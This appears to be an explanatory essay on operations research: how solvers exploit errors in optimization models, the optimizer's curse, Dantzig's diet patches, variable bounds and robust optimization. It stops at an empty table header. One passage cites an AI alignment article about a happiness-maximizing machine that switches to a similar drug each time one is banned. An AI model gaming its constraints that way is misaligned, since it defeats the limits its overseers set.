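# How operations research guards against solvers exploiting errors in model formulation

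## What an optimization model is, and why solvers find its mistakes

Operations research uses mathematical models to decide how to allocate limited resources such as factory hours, fuel, money or food stocks. It grew out of military planning in the Second World War, and airlines, refineries, grid operators and aid agencies now use it for routine decisions. Much of the field works with optimization models. An analyst writes down the available choices, the limits on them and the quantity to maximize or minimize, and a computer program then searches for the best choice.

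The program uses only the written description. If the description contains a mistake, the plan that scores best on paper may be poor, impossible or even absurd in practice. When the mathematician George Dantzig modeled his own diet, the solution included hundreds of gallons of vinegar. Practitioners have dealt with this problem since the 1950s. They cap the variables, leave margins for uncertain data, test how the answer changes with different input numbers, and have people read the plan before anyone carries it out. Each safeguard is based on an assumption about the kind of mistake the model contains, so it helps to see first how a mistake in the model affects the plan.

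### A plan for two products

Suppose a workshop makes two products and has 100 units of capacity a week. One item of either product uses one unit. The accountant lists a profit of 10 on the first product and 9.9 on the second. With x₁ and x₂ for the quantities made, the written model, or *formulation*, is:

maximize 10x₁ + 9.9x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

The quantities x₁ and x₂ are the *variables*, total profit is the *objective*, and each inequality is a *constraint*. A plan that meets every constraint is *feasible*, and all such plans make up the feasible set. The *solver* is the software that searches this set for the plan with the best objective value. The model is a *linear program* because its objective and constraints are linear, meaning they only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers.

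The solver's plan is to make 100 of the first product and none of the second, for a profit of 1,000. Suppose the accountant forgot a packaging cost and the first product really earns 9.8 per unit. The plan then earns 980, while making 100 of the second product would have earned 990. A 2% error in one number has led the solver to choose the wrong product for the whole plan. The loss is only about 1%, because the two products were almost equally profitable, but correcting the error means replacing the entire plan, which matters to a workshop that has already bought materials or signed contracts.

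The all-or-nothing answer comes from geometry. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the feasible set is a triangle whose corners are "make nothing", "make 100 of the first" and "make 100 of the second". Every plan in the triangle is a weighted average of the three corners. Since profit is linear, the profit of any plan is the same weighted average of the corner profits, which are 0, 1,000 and 990. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no plan inside the triangle can beat the best corner. The argument holds for any linear program with a bounded feasible set, however many variables it has. (If two corners tie, so does every point on the line between them.)

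This has two consequences for errors. First, the plan changes in jumps as the data change. The solver's answer stays the same while the first profit falls from 10 towards 9.9, then switches to the opposite corner just below 9.9. Second, constraints hold with nothing to spare at a corner, so the solver leaves no margin unless the formulation includes one. If the real capacity turns out to be 97, the optimal plan for 100 items is infeasible, while a plan for 90 would still work.

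### What a proof of optimality proves

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The triangle is convex, but a ring is not, and neither is the set of plans in which a firm must buy a whole number of machines. An optimization problem is convex when its feasible set is convex and its objective has a suitable shape. In a maximization problem, the graph of the objective must never dip below the straight line between any two of its points. Every linear objective meets this condition.

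In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global optimum. If some distant feasible plan had a higher objective value than the current plan, every point on the straight line between them would also be feasible, and the objective along that line would be at least as high as a straight-line interpolation between the two values. Even a small step toward the better plan would then improve the objective, so the current plan could not be a local optimum. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe count linear programs among the problems that people can solve reliably and efficiently. For nonconvex problems, people usually use local methods. These can handle very large problems, such as training neural networks, but they don't show how far the answer falls short of the best one.

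Convex problems also come with a certificate, a short calculation that lets anyone check the answer without trusting the solver. In the workshop, put a price of 10 on each unit of capacity. Then for any feasible plan

10x₁ + 9.9x₂ ≤ 10x₁ + 10x₂ = 10(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 10 × 100 = 1,000.

No feasible plan can earn more than 1,000, and the solver's plan earns 1,000, so it is optimal. The price of 10 is also the *shadow price* of capacity, which is how much the best profit rises when the workshop gains one more unit.

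Finding the price that gives the tightest ceiling is itself an optimization problem, called the *dual* of the original. The general version starts with minimizing a cost f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0. For any multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, the smallest value of f₀(x) + Σλᵢfᵢ(x) over all x is a lower bound on the lowest feasible cost, because every added term is zero or negative at a feasible x. Optimization Lab's *Duality*, a set of lecture notes, gives the proof in two lines. The bound holds whether or not the problem is convex. Under mild conditions, the best bound for a convex problem equals the optimum, but a nonconvex problem can leave a gap between them.

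The certificate applies only to the model, because the chain of inequalities above uses the figures 10, 9.9 and 100 as the accountant and the analyst wrote them down. If the first product really earns 9.8, the certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but the workshop takes in 980. A second solver given the same model would confirm the wrong plan. A more powerful solver can make things worse, because a weak search may miss an error that an exact one is certain to exploit.

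### Four kinds of mistake

The simplest mistake is wrong data, such as a profit of 10 that should be 9.8. A wrong number in the objective costs money, while one in a constraint can make the plan impossible to carry out.

A formulation may also lack a constraint, even if all its numbers are correct. The missing constraint is often so obvious to the people involved that nobody thought to write it down. If the shops will take only 60 of the first product, the plan for 100 leaves 40 in the warehouse.

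The objective can also be wrong. The workshop's owner may care about keeping customers, some of whom will go elsewhere once the workshop stops making the second product. Weekly profit is then a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the analyst uses in place of what the owner wants. More accurate profit figures or more complete constraints do not fix a wrong objective.

The fourth kind of mistake is using a learned function outside its data. Many models now contain a function fitted to past records, such as a curve that predicts sales from price. Such a function can be accurate on average and badly wrong in one small region, and the solver will choose a plan in that region if the predicted values there are high. Unlike a wrong entry in a table, which is off by the same amount whatever the plan, a learned function has an error that depends on the plan the solver chooses. Bastani, Bastani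 and McLaughlin (2026) give a minimal example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. The true outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks just short of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted through the origin keeps rising up to the maximum dose. With the peak at 99% of the maximum dose and a peak value of 100, the typical error of the fitted line is below 6. The optimizer nevertheless chooses the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is 0. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited supply of noise-free observations.

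### The optimizer's curse

In the workshop example, the accountant overstated the first product's profit. If the accountant had instead listed that profit too low, at 9.6, the solver would have chosen the second product, the forecast of 990 would have been correct, and nobody would have noticed the error. A solver is more likely to choose a product when its profit is overestimated than when it is underestimated, so the forecast for the chosen plan tends to be too high even when the accountant's errors are as often low as high.

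Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and worked out its size. They consider a decision maker with n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, the figure that an analysis with unlimited time and money would produce, and an estimate Vᵢ, the figure that, say, 50,000 dollars of consulting will buy. The estimates are unbiased, so each is right on average for its own option. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, needs one line:

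Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The first step holds because μₘ is the largest true value, and the second because Vₖ is the largest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, and that option's estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the estimates never put another option ahead of the truly best one.

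For a sense of scale, take three options that are all worth exactly 0, with independent, normally distributed estimates whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of three such draws lies below a value v only if all three do, so its probability distribution is the cube of the distribution of a single draw. Its mean is 0.85. The decision maker expects 0.85, gets 0, and has made no error that anyone could find in a single estimate. With n options the cube becomes an nth power and the mean climbs:

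| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

For 30 options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The mean grows slowly with the number of options, n, and can never exceed √(2 ln n), which is about 5.3 for a million options.

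The workshop fits this scheme because each corner of its feasible set is an option. Suppose ten products compete for the 100 units of capacity, and each truly earns 9.9 per unit. The accountant's figures have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The solver puts all the capacity into the product with the highest listed profit, which on average is 9.9 + 1.54 × 0.2, or about 10.21 per unit, so the average forecast profit is about 1,021 when the actual profit is 990.

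Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the decision maker usually chooses it, and its estimate is unbiased, so the expected disappointment is small. Smith and Winkler also computed the effect for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but an error in their simulation model made the printed disappointments too small. Their 2007 correction shows that disappointment shrinks more slowly than the article had reported as the options move apart. At Δ = 1, one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision maker chooses correctly 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.54, where the article had printed 0.22. At Δ = 2 the figures are 92% and 0.21, and at Δ = 3 they are 98% and 0.07.

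The effect is also weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop one oil field, all based on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, every estimate is too high, and choosing among them adds no further bias. In their simplest case, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The winning estimate has a 75% chance of being too high if the errors are independent, but only a 50% chance if they are perfectly shared, in which case the average disappointment is zero. The plans a solver compares usually share many coefficients, so a million feasible plans act like far fewer than a million independent options.

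A related effect in auctions, the winner's curse, has been known for longer. The highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review that gives the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope as an example, with winning bids totaling $900 million and second-highest bids totaling $370 million. The gap shows how widely informed estimates of the same land can differ, though it does not by itself prove that the winners overpaid.

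The optimizer's curse affects the forecast, and the decision may still be sound, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse*. In the example of the ten equal products, any choice earns 990, so the harm comes from budgeting for 1,021.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision maker believed before the analysis. The decision maker specifies those beliefs as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values, and also specifies how accurate each estimate is. Bayes' rule then gives a revised distribution for each true value, and the decision maker ranks the options by the means of these distributions, called posterior means.

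When everything is normally distributed the arithmetic is simple. Suppose true values scatter around a prior mean with standard deviation τ, and estimate i has an error with standard deviation σᵢ. Then

posterior mean = prior mean + αᵢ × (Vᵢ − prior mean), where αᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²).

α is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which barely changes, and close to 0 for a noisy one, which moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

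Posterior means stay right on average even when the solver picks the largest of them. An option's posterior mean is, by definition, the average of its true value over all cases with the same estimates. Those estimates, which the decision maker has, also determine which option the solver picks, so the chosen option's true value is on average equal to its posterior mean. The same doesn't hold for raw estimates, because they are right on average for given true values, which nobody knows when the decision is made. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this argument and adds that choosing by posterior means is on average at least as good as choosing by raw estimates.

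The correction changes the choice mainly when the estimates differ in precision. In the example of the two products, suppose that profits in this trade scatter around 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the accountant's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both products, α is 0.8 for both. The listed 10 becomes 9.90 and the listed 9.9 becomes 9.82, so the workshop should still make the first product, but the forecast falls from 1,000 to 990. If instead the first product is new and its cost is poorly known, so that its error has a standard deviation of 0.4, its α drops to 0.2 and its corrected profit to 9.60, and the workshop should make the second product. Ranking by raw estimates favours whatever the analyst knows least about, because large errors produce the highest estimates. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which separates three definitions of the winner's curse in randomized experiments,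 concludes that the right correction depends on the decision maker's aim and the size of the effects.

The same substitution works for the objective of a larger linear program, where the analyst replaces each listed profit with its posterior mean before solving, but it does not work for the constraints. If the errors are symmetric, a plan that uses exactly the average capacity will fail about half the time, however well that average is estimated.

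The guarantee holds only if the prior matches how the true values are scattered, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also points out. An analyst who knows little will tend to assume too wide a scatter, which pushes α towards 1 and leaves part of the bias in place. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, in which the estimates help to set the average towards which they shrink. Companies that run many similar experiments can learn the scatter from experience, but a firm choosing once among three unfamiliar investments has no such experience to draw on. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version of the method reduced bias more than existing ones in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

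Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't need them. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable value and picks the option that can withstand the largest errors without falling below it. If the least acceptable profit is 9.7, the new product, estimated at 10, can fall short of its estimate by 0.3, or 0.75 of its standard deviation. The established product, estimated at 9.9, can fall short by only 0.2, but that is two of its standard deviations, so the rule picks it. If the least acceptable profit is 9.9, the rule picks the new product instead. The rule replaces the prior with a threshold, which someone still has to justify.

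A second remedy that needs no prior is to make two independent estimates of each option, then use the first to choose and the second to forecast. The error in the second estimate does not affect the choice, so the forecast is unbiased. However, the choice uses only part of the evidence.

This remedy relies on estimates being right on average before selection, and a fitted function's estimates may not be. In the dose example, two halves of the data yield the same rising line, so both point to the maximum dose. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and in 35 that prediction came from the same model used to select the decision.

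## Dantzig's diet: missing limits and a wrong data entry

Dantzig's vinegar came from a reworked version of an older problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the lowest cost of an adequate diet. He took retail prices for 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and minimum daily amounts of nine nutrients, including calories, from the National Research Council, and looked for the cheapest combination that met all nine minimums. No exact method existed, so Stigler eliminated any food that some mixture of the others could beat, compared the rest by trial, and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices.

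Two years later Dantzig devised the simplex method, which walks from corner to corner of the feasible set and stops when no neighbouring corner improves the objective. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data. Nine clerks with desk calculators worked for about 120 man-days and found the exact optimum, $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's figure. A modern solver needs a millisecond. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reports an optimum of $39.66, made up of five foods. The prices in the same table give the weights:

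| Food | Dollars a year | Pounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | 22.28 | 378 |
| Wheat flour | 10.77 | 299 |
| Cabbage | 4.09 | 111 |
| Spinach | 1.83 | 23 |
| Beef liver | 0.69 | 2.6 |

That is more than a pound of dried beans a day. The list of foods is short because the solution is at a corner of the model, where the number of foods in the diet can't exceed the number of nutrient requirements it meets exactly. This diet meets five exactly (calories, calcium, riboflavin and vitamins A and C), so it contains only five foods.

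Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and custom. Some later food-aid models estimate these factors from data. Least-cost diets are still used in teaching and food policy, as Wallingford and Masters (2025) note, but it may have been a mistake for Dantzig to try to eat the one he calculated.

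### A diet for one person

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation in California, where his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. He loaded data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and kept the plan under 1,500 calories a day. He no longer cared about cost but wanted to feel full. Since no table lists fullness, he used dry weight as a proxy and had the program maximize the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, since analysts solve models for other people to follow.

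The first plan was strange but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero. Because of this error, the objective counted each pound of vinegar as a pound of solid food. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and took it off the list instead of correcting the entry.

That was probably the better repair. If the story has the amount right, the table must have listed vinegar at no more than 3 calories a gallon for 500 gallons to fit under 1,500 calories. Real vinegar has several hundred, so the calorie entry was wrong too. If Dantzig had corrected only the water content, to about 95%, a gallon would still have added 0.4 pounds of dry weight for almost no calories, and the vinegar would have stayed in the plan. A cap would have hidden both errors. With a limit of one cup a day, the solver would have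 put a cup of vinegar in every menu and counted it as half a pound of solid food.

The next day's plan contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. This time the model had no limit on salt, so it could produce such a plan even with correct data. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't limit salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, and he wrote that this was how upper bounds on variables began in linear programming. The cap restricted only bouillon, while a limit on total salt would have covered every salty food on the list.

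The next plan included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. After he added that limit to the model, the new plan was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.

The bran and molasses solutions were partly the fault of the objective, although both also look like missing constraints, and Dantzig treated the bran as one. Dry weight is a poor measure of fullness at these quantities, partly because it is linear, so the second pound of bran counts as much as the first.

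Anne had been reading the menus and found some good ideas in them. She ended the exercise by putting her husband on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig wrote this account nearly forty years later, and at least one of the amounts must be wrong. Two pounds of ordinary molasses contain about 2,200 calories by the figures in Stigler's table, far over Dantzig's calorie limit. The order of events matters more here than the quantities.

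### Why one patch leads to another

A stripped-down version of the diet, with only the calorie limit left in, shows what happened to the bran. Let wⱼ be the dry weight of one unit of food j, kⱼ its calories and xⱼ the amount eaten:

maximize Σwⱼxⱼ
subject to Σkⱼxⱼ ≤ 1,500, xⱼ ≥ 0

The solver allots all 1,500 calories to the food with the highest ratio wⱼ/kⱼ. If the analyst caps that food, the solver uses it up to the cap and fills the remaining calories with the food that has the second-highest ratio. Suppose bran provides 0.40 grams of dry weight per calorie and molasses 0.35. Without a cap, the plan is all bran and scores 600 grams. With bran capped at 200 calories, the solver adds 1,300 calories of molasses, and the plan scores 80 + 455 = 535 grams. The score drops by only 11%, and the diet is no more edible. A small drop after a patch suggests that the solver has found a close substitute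 for whatever the patch excluded.

With more nutrients in the model, a replacement food also has to supply the nutrients the capped food supplied, so it tends to be similar in composition. Dantzig noticed this about bran and molasses.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, describes the same pattern in general terms. If someone forbids a plan that a search chose for its high score, the search is likely to settle on the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. The article's example is a machine built to maximize human happiness. Its programmers penalize giving people heroin, then cocaine, then a list of other drugs, and each time the machine switches to a similar option. The argument applies only when there are too many similar options for anyone to list. It fails in tic-tac-toe, where a player who wants to rule out the centre square can check every other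 square.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that maximizing a target while ruling out some bad solutions by ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and that he doesn't expect anyone to build systems that way. Operations researchers do something very similar, using limits instead of penalties, and in a model like Dantzig's they can add all the limits they need. Dantzig's list had about 500 foods. If each patch puts a sensible cap on one more food, then after 500 patches no plan can contain an absurd amount of anything. That would take well over a year at one patch a day, but the patching would normally end much sooner. In the stripped-down model, it ends once the capped foods at the top of the ranking together use up the 1,500 calories. If an average cap allows 150 calories, about ten foods are enough. Foods with almost no calories, like bouillon,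 come first in the ranking but use up almost none of the limit, so they need patches in addition to those ten.

Repeated patching can be a rigorous method. In the 1950s Dantzig, Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used it to find the shortest round trip through 49 cities. *On the Solution of Traveling Salesman Problems* (1998) describes how they started from a linear program that required little more than two links at every city. That program allowed several separate loops, so they added inequalities that forbid particular groups of cities from forming a loop among themselves. Every round trip through all the cities satisfies these inequalities, so adding them could not exclude the right answer. They could also tell when they were done, because they had an exact definition of a round trip, whereas Dantzig had no such definition of an acceptable dinner.

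### Bounding every variable in advance

Gerald Brown and Richard Rosenthal of the Naval Postgraduate School recommended setting limits before solving, rather than adding them after a bad plan appears. One of the working rules they drew from hundreds of projects in *Optimization Tradecraft* (2008) is to bound all decisions because, they argue, no real decision is unlimited. Solvers already derive bounds from the other constraints, but they can't detect bogus data behind those constraints or a feature missing from the model.

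Their check divides the world's annual steel production by the steel the model uses per car. If the answer is 2.1 cars or 10 trillion, either the data are wrong or the model misdescribes how car production uses steel. A ridiculously high answer may also mean that steel never limits the plan, in which case the analyst can drop that constraint.

For Dantzig's diet, the test amounts to dividing 1,500 calories by the calories in one unit of each food. Vinegar would have come out at 500 gallons or more and bouillon at around 200 cubes, and Dantzig would have seen both before running the program. The test also flags foods whose numbers are correct. By Stigler's table, 1,500 calories of spinach weigh about 17 pounds, which is accurate but still shows that spinach needs a cap. Someone has to check each flagged food and decide whether it has a wrong number or needs a limit.

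Brown and Rosenthal give a second reason for tight bounds. Almost any smooth relationship is close to a straight line over a narrow enough range, so bounds keep the plan where a linear model is roughly true. For example, dry weight may well be a fair guide to fullness for between one and three slices of bread.

The obvious way to write an upper bound is as an extra equation, so capping 500 foods would have added 500 equations. In 1957, solving general systems of much more than 200 equations was impractical. Dantzig (1955), in *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming*, developed shortcuts for systems with special structure. Dantzig and Johnson (1957), in *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming*, explain how to handle bounds without the extra equations. The ordinary simplex method holds most variables at zero and solves for the rest. Their version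 can also hold a variable at its upper bound, and it cuts a step short if any variable would pass its limit.

The dates fit Dantzig's account of how bounds began, but he and Johnson list factory capacity and traffic on transport links as the uses for bounds, and these would have led planners to the same idea without the bouillon episode. Dantzig and Johnson also observe that bounds bring more activities into a plan, because the favoured ones can no longer "carry the whole load."

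The drawback is that the limits can then determine the solution. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* has a small model of a diet of corn, milk and bread, limited to 10 servings of each. The cheapest diet is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. If the limits on milk and bread are raised to 11, the cheapest diet contains no corn and costs $2.99. With no limits, it is 10 servings of milk and about 12 of bread, for $2.91. The first diet included corn only because of the limit of 10, which is the default value in the site's online form.

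*Diet and Other Input Models* (Fourer, Gay and Kernighan, 2003) gives a textbook example of solving and revising a model. The task is to meet a week's vitamin requirements at the lowest cost from eight kinds of packaged dinner. The first optimum is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. The revised model has limits of 2 to 10 packages for every dinner, a calorie range, and a sodium limit of 40,000 milligrams, which together leave no feasible plan. Raising the sodium limit to 50,000 milligrams produces a diet for $118.06, about a third more than the first. In that diet, three dinners are at the maximum of 10 and three are at the minimum of 2. The sodium limit and the vitamin B2 requirement determine the amounts of the other two, beef and spaghetti. The diet therefore depends largely on the choice of 2 and 10 as limits.

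### A network that met the rule

Bounds on individual variables don't rule out a plan whose parts are each reasonable but unreasonable in combination. IBM's *Define all constraints*, a page of advice for users of its solver, describes a telecommunication network that must have at least two paths between every pair of nodes, so that it survives a failure. A solver can meet this rule with one huge loop through all the nodes, because any two nodes on a loop are connected in both directions, but one of the two paths may be very long. The client rejects the design, and the modeler adds limits on path length.

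Fortz, Labbé and Maffioli (2000), in *Solving the Two-Connected Network with Bounded Meshes Problem*, report the same result for 52 centres in Belgium. The cheapest network that met the two-path rule was the shortest round trip through all of them. The rule requires at least two links at every centre, so the network needs at least 52 links, and a loop uses exactly that many. But when one link fails, the traffic it carried has to travel around the other 51.

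No cap on a variable could have prevented this, because each variable records whether to build one particular link and is already limited to 0 or 1. The fix has to constrain the design as a whole. Fortz and colleagues required every link to belong to a loop no longer than a fixed length. This made the problem much harder, and they needed approximate methods for all but small networks.

IBM concludes that a sound initial problem description is the surest safeguard. That is true, but it doesn't help much in finding what the description leaves out. Fortz and colleagues knew of research on such networks going back to 1969, but they knew of no one who had included a limit of this kind in the design problem.

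### What the safeguard takes for granted

Dantzig could cap his foods one by one because he had a list of them, and he could choose sensible caps because each variable was an amount of a familiar food. Three cubes and a couple of cupfuls are guesses, but anyone who has eaten soup and cereal can make them. An analyst has much less to go on when a variable is a weight in a scoring formula, or when the model has a million variables and nobody has looked at most of them.

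People who knew things the model left out also read each plan before anyone acted on it. Dantzig tasted the bouillon and found that even four cubes were too many, and Anne objected to the bran. Their checks worked because the errors were enormous. If the table had overstated the protein in bread by 10%, the computer would have printed an ordinary-looking menu with slightly too little protein, and Anne would have cooked it without noticing the error.

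## The PILOT4 model: small data errors and robust optimization

In some models, a very small data error makes the whole plan impossible to carry out. The usual example is PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. It comes from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs, some from real applications, that developers use to test solvers. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) opens with PILOT4 to make the case for its method, which looks for the best plan that stays feasible for every value the data might take within a stated range.

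### Constraint 372

Constraint 372 of PILOT4 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405. In the optimal plan only eight of these variables differ from zero:

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.32 | 104,958.32 |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.83 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.44 |
| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.38 |
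| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.87 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.30 |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.31 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.80 |

The seven negative products add up to −104,934.9. Adding the positive product gives 23.4, so the plan meets the requirement with no slack.

A coefficient such as −8.598819 looks like a measurement or a forecast, and Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that such numbers are right to three or four digits at most. The 1 in front of x₈₈₀ is probably part of the model's logic, and exact. If all seven of the other coefficients are really 0.1% larger in size, the negative total grows by 104.9 and the sum drops from 23.4 to −81.5. The shortfall is about 450% of the requirement. (An earlier article, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, prints an error of 0.01% for this result, but the coefficients produce it only at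 0.1%.)

The seven errors are unlikely to all take their worst values at once, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the draws, and the shortfall exceeded 150% of the requirement in 18% of all draws. They report a mean shortfall of 125%, which must cover only the failed draws, because the products in the table imply a mean of about 60% over all draws.

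A failure rate of one half is normal for a constraint that a plan meets exactly. The constraint in PILOT4 fails unusually badly because the requirement is the small difference between two totals of about 105,000. Even a tiny percentage error in the totals is large compared with that difference.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for the same problem in 90 NETLIB models. They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise. Random errors of 0.01% broke some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 models, and by more than 100% in six of those. The worst case was again PILOT4, at 210,000%.

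The study's choice of which numbers to treat as uncertain was a guess based on how they look. An untidy coefficient can be an exact unit conversion, and the errors in two coefficients from the same instrument may cancel. The results therefore show how fragile the plans are under plausible errors, but not that the plans would have failed in use. In the other 77 models, errors of this size did no comparable damage.

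### Deriving the robust counterpart

Take a single constraint Σaⱼxⱼ ≤ b. The analyst's figure for coefficient j is āⱼ, and the true value may differ from it by up to δⱼ. Write

aⱼ = āⱼ + δⱼζⱼ,

where ζⱼ lies between −1 and 1 and measures the error as a fraction of its maximum. The *uncertainty set* contains all the combinations of errors ζ₁, …, ζₙ that the plan must withstand. Since there are infinitely many combinations, the constraint has turned into infinitely many constraints, and no solver accepts such a list.

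Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, get back to a finite model in three steps. A plan that withstands the worst combination withstands them all, so the constraint becomes

Σāⱼxⱼ + (largest value of Σδⱼxⱼζⱼ over the uncertainty set) ≤ b.

The term in brackets is a safety margin whose size depends on the plan. Finding it is a maximization problem, which the second step replaces with its dual, a minimization with the same optimal value. The third step drops the "minimize", because every feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the margin. If the constraint holds with any such bound in place of the margin, it also holds with the margin itself, so the solver can choose the dual variables along with the plan. The resulting model is the *robust counterpart*, and its solution is the best plan that is safe for the whole uncertainty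 set.

The analyst can turn an uncertain objective into one more constraint by adding a variable t, maximizing t, and requiring the profit to be at least t for all the data in the set.

In the interval model, each coefficient may take any value in its range, independently of the others. The worst error pushes every term upwards, so the margin is Σδⱼ|xⱼ|. To keep the model linear, the analyst adds a variable yⱼ for each xⱼ, requires −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, and writes the margin as Σδⱼyⱼ. A. L. Soyster published the first model of this type in 1973. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call his version extremely conservative because it protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once.

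**Ellipsoids.** To leave out the combinations in which everything goes wrong together, the analyst can require Σζⱼ² ≤ Ω². The errors then lie in a ball of radius Ω, which is an ellipsoid when measured in the original coefficients. Among all points of the ball, the one that points in the same direction as the vector of the δⱼxⱼ does the most harm, and the margin is

Ω √(Σ(δⱼxⱼ)²).

With 100 terms of equal size, the interval margin is 100 times a single term, while the ellipsoid margin is only 10Ω times. The counterpart becomes a conic quadratic program instead of a linear one, but solvers handle this convex type well at large sizes. If the errors are independent, average zero and stay within their ranges, the probability that the constraint fails is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is 1.1% for Ω = 3 and less than one in a million for Ω = 5.26.

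**Budgets.** In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a set that limits how many coefficients go wrong together and keeps the model linear. Each ζⱼ stays between −1 and 1, and the sizes of all the errors add up to at most Γ. For a whole number Γ, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. The dual of this small problem is

minimize Γz + Σpⱼ
subject to z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ|, z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0,

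so the robust counterpart is

Σāⱼxⱼ + Γz + Σpⱼ ≤ b, z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼyⱼ, −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0.

With Γ = 0 this is the nominal model, and with Γ = n it is Soyster's.

A budget plan can stay feasible even when more than Γ coefficients are wrong, because some errors offset others. If the n errors are independent and average zero, the probability that the constraint fails is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). The proof splits each δⱼ|xⱼ| into the part above z, which pⱼ covers in full, and a remainder of at most z. The constraint can fail only if the errors on the remainders add up to more than Γz. The square root of the sum of the squared remainders is at most z√n, so Γz is at least Γ/√n times that root. The ellipsoid bound therefore applies with Ω = Γ/√n.

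These derivations follow fixed rules. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to carry them out for interval, budget and other polyhedral uncertainty sets, all of which give linear programs.

### One capacity constraint, four plans

In the two-product workshop, suppose the profits of 10 and 9.9 are correct, but the capacity that one item uses may differ from 1 by up to 10%. The capacity is still 100 units. The best plans are as follows, with the chance of exceeding capacity calculated for independent errors spread evenly over their ranges:

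| Uncertainty set | First product | Second product | Profit | Chance of exceeding capacity |
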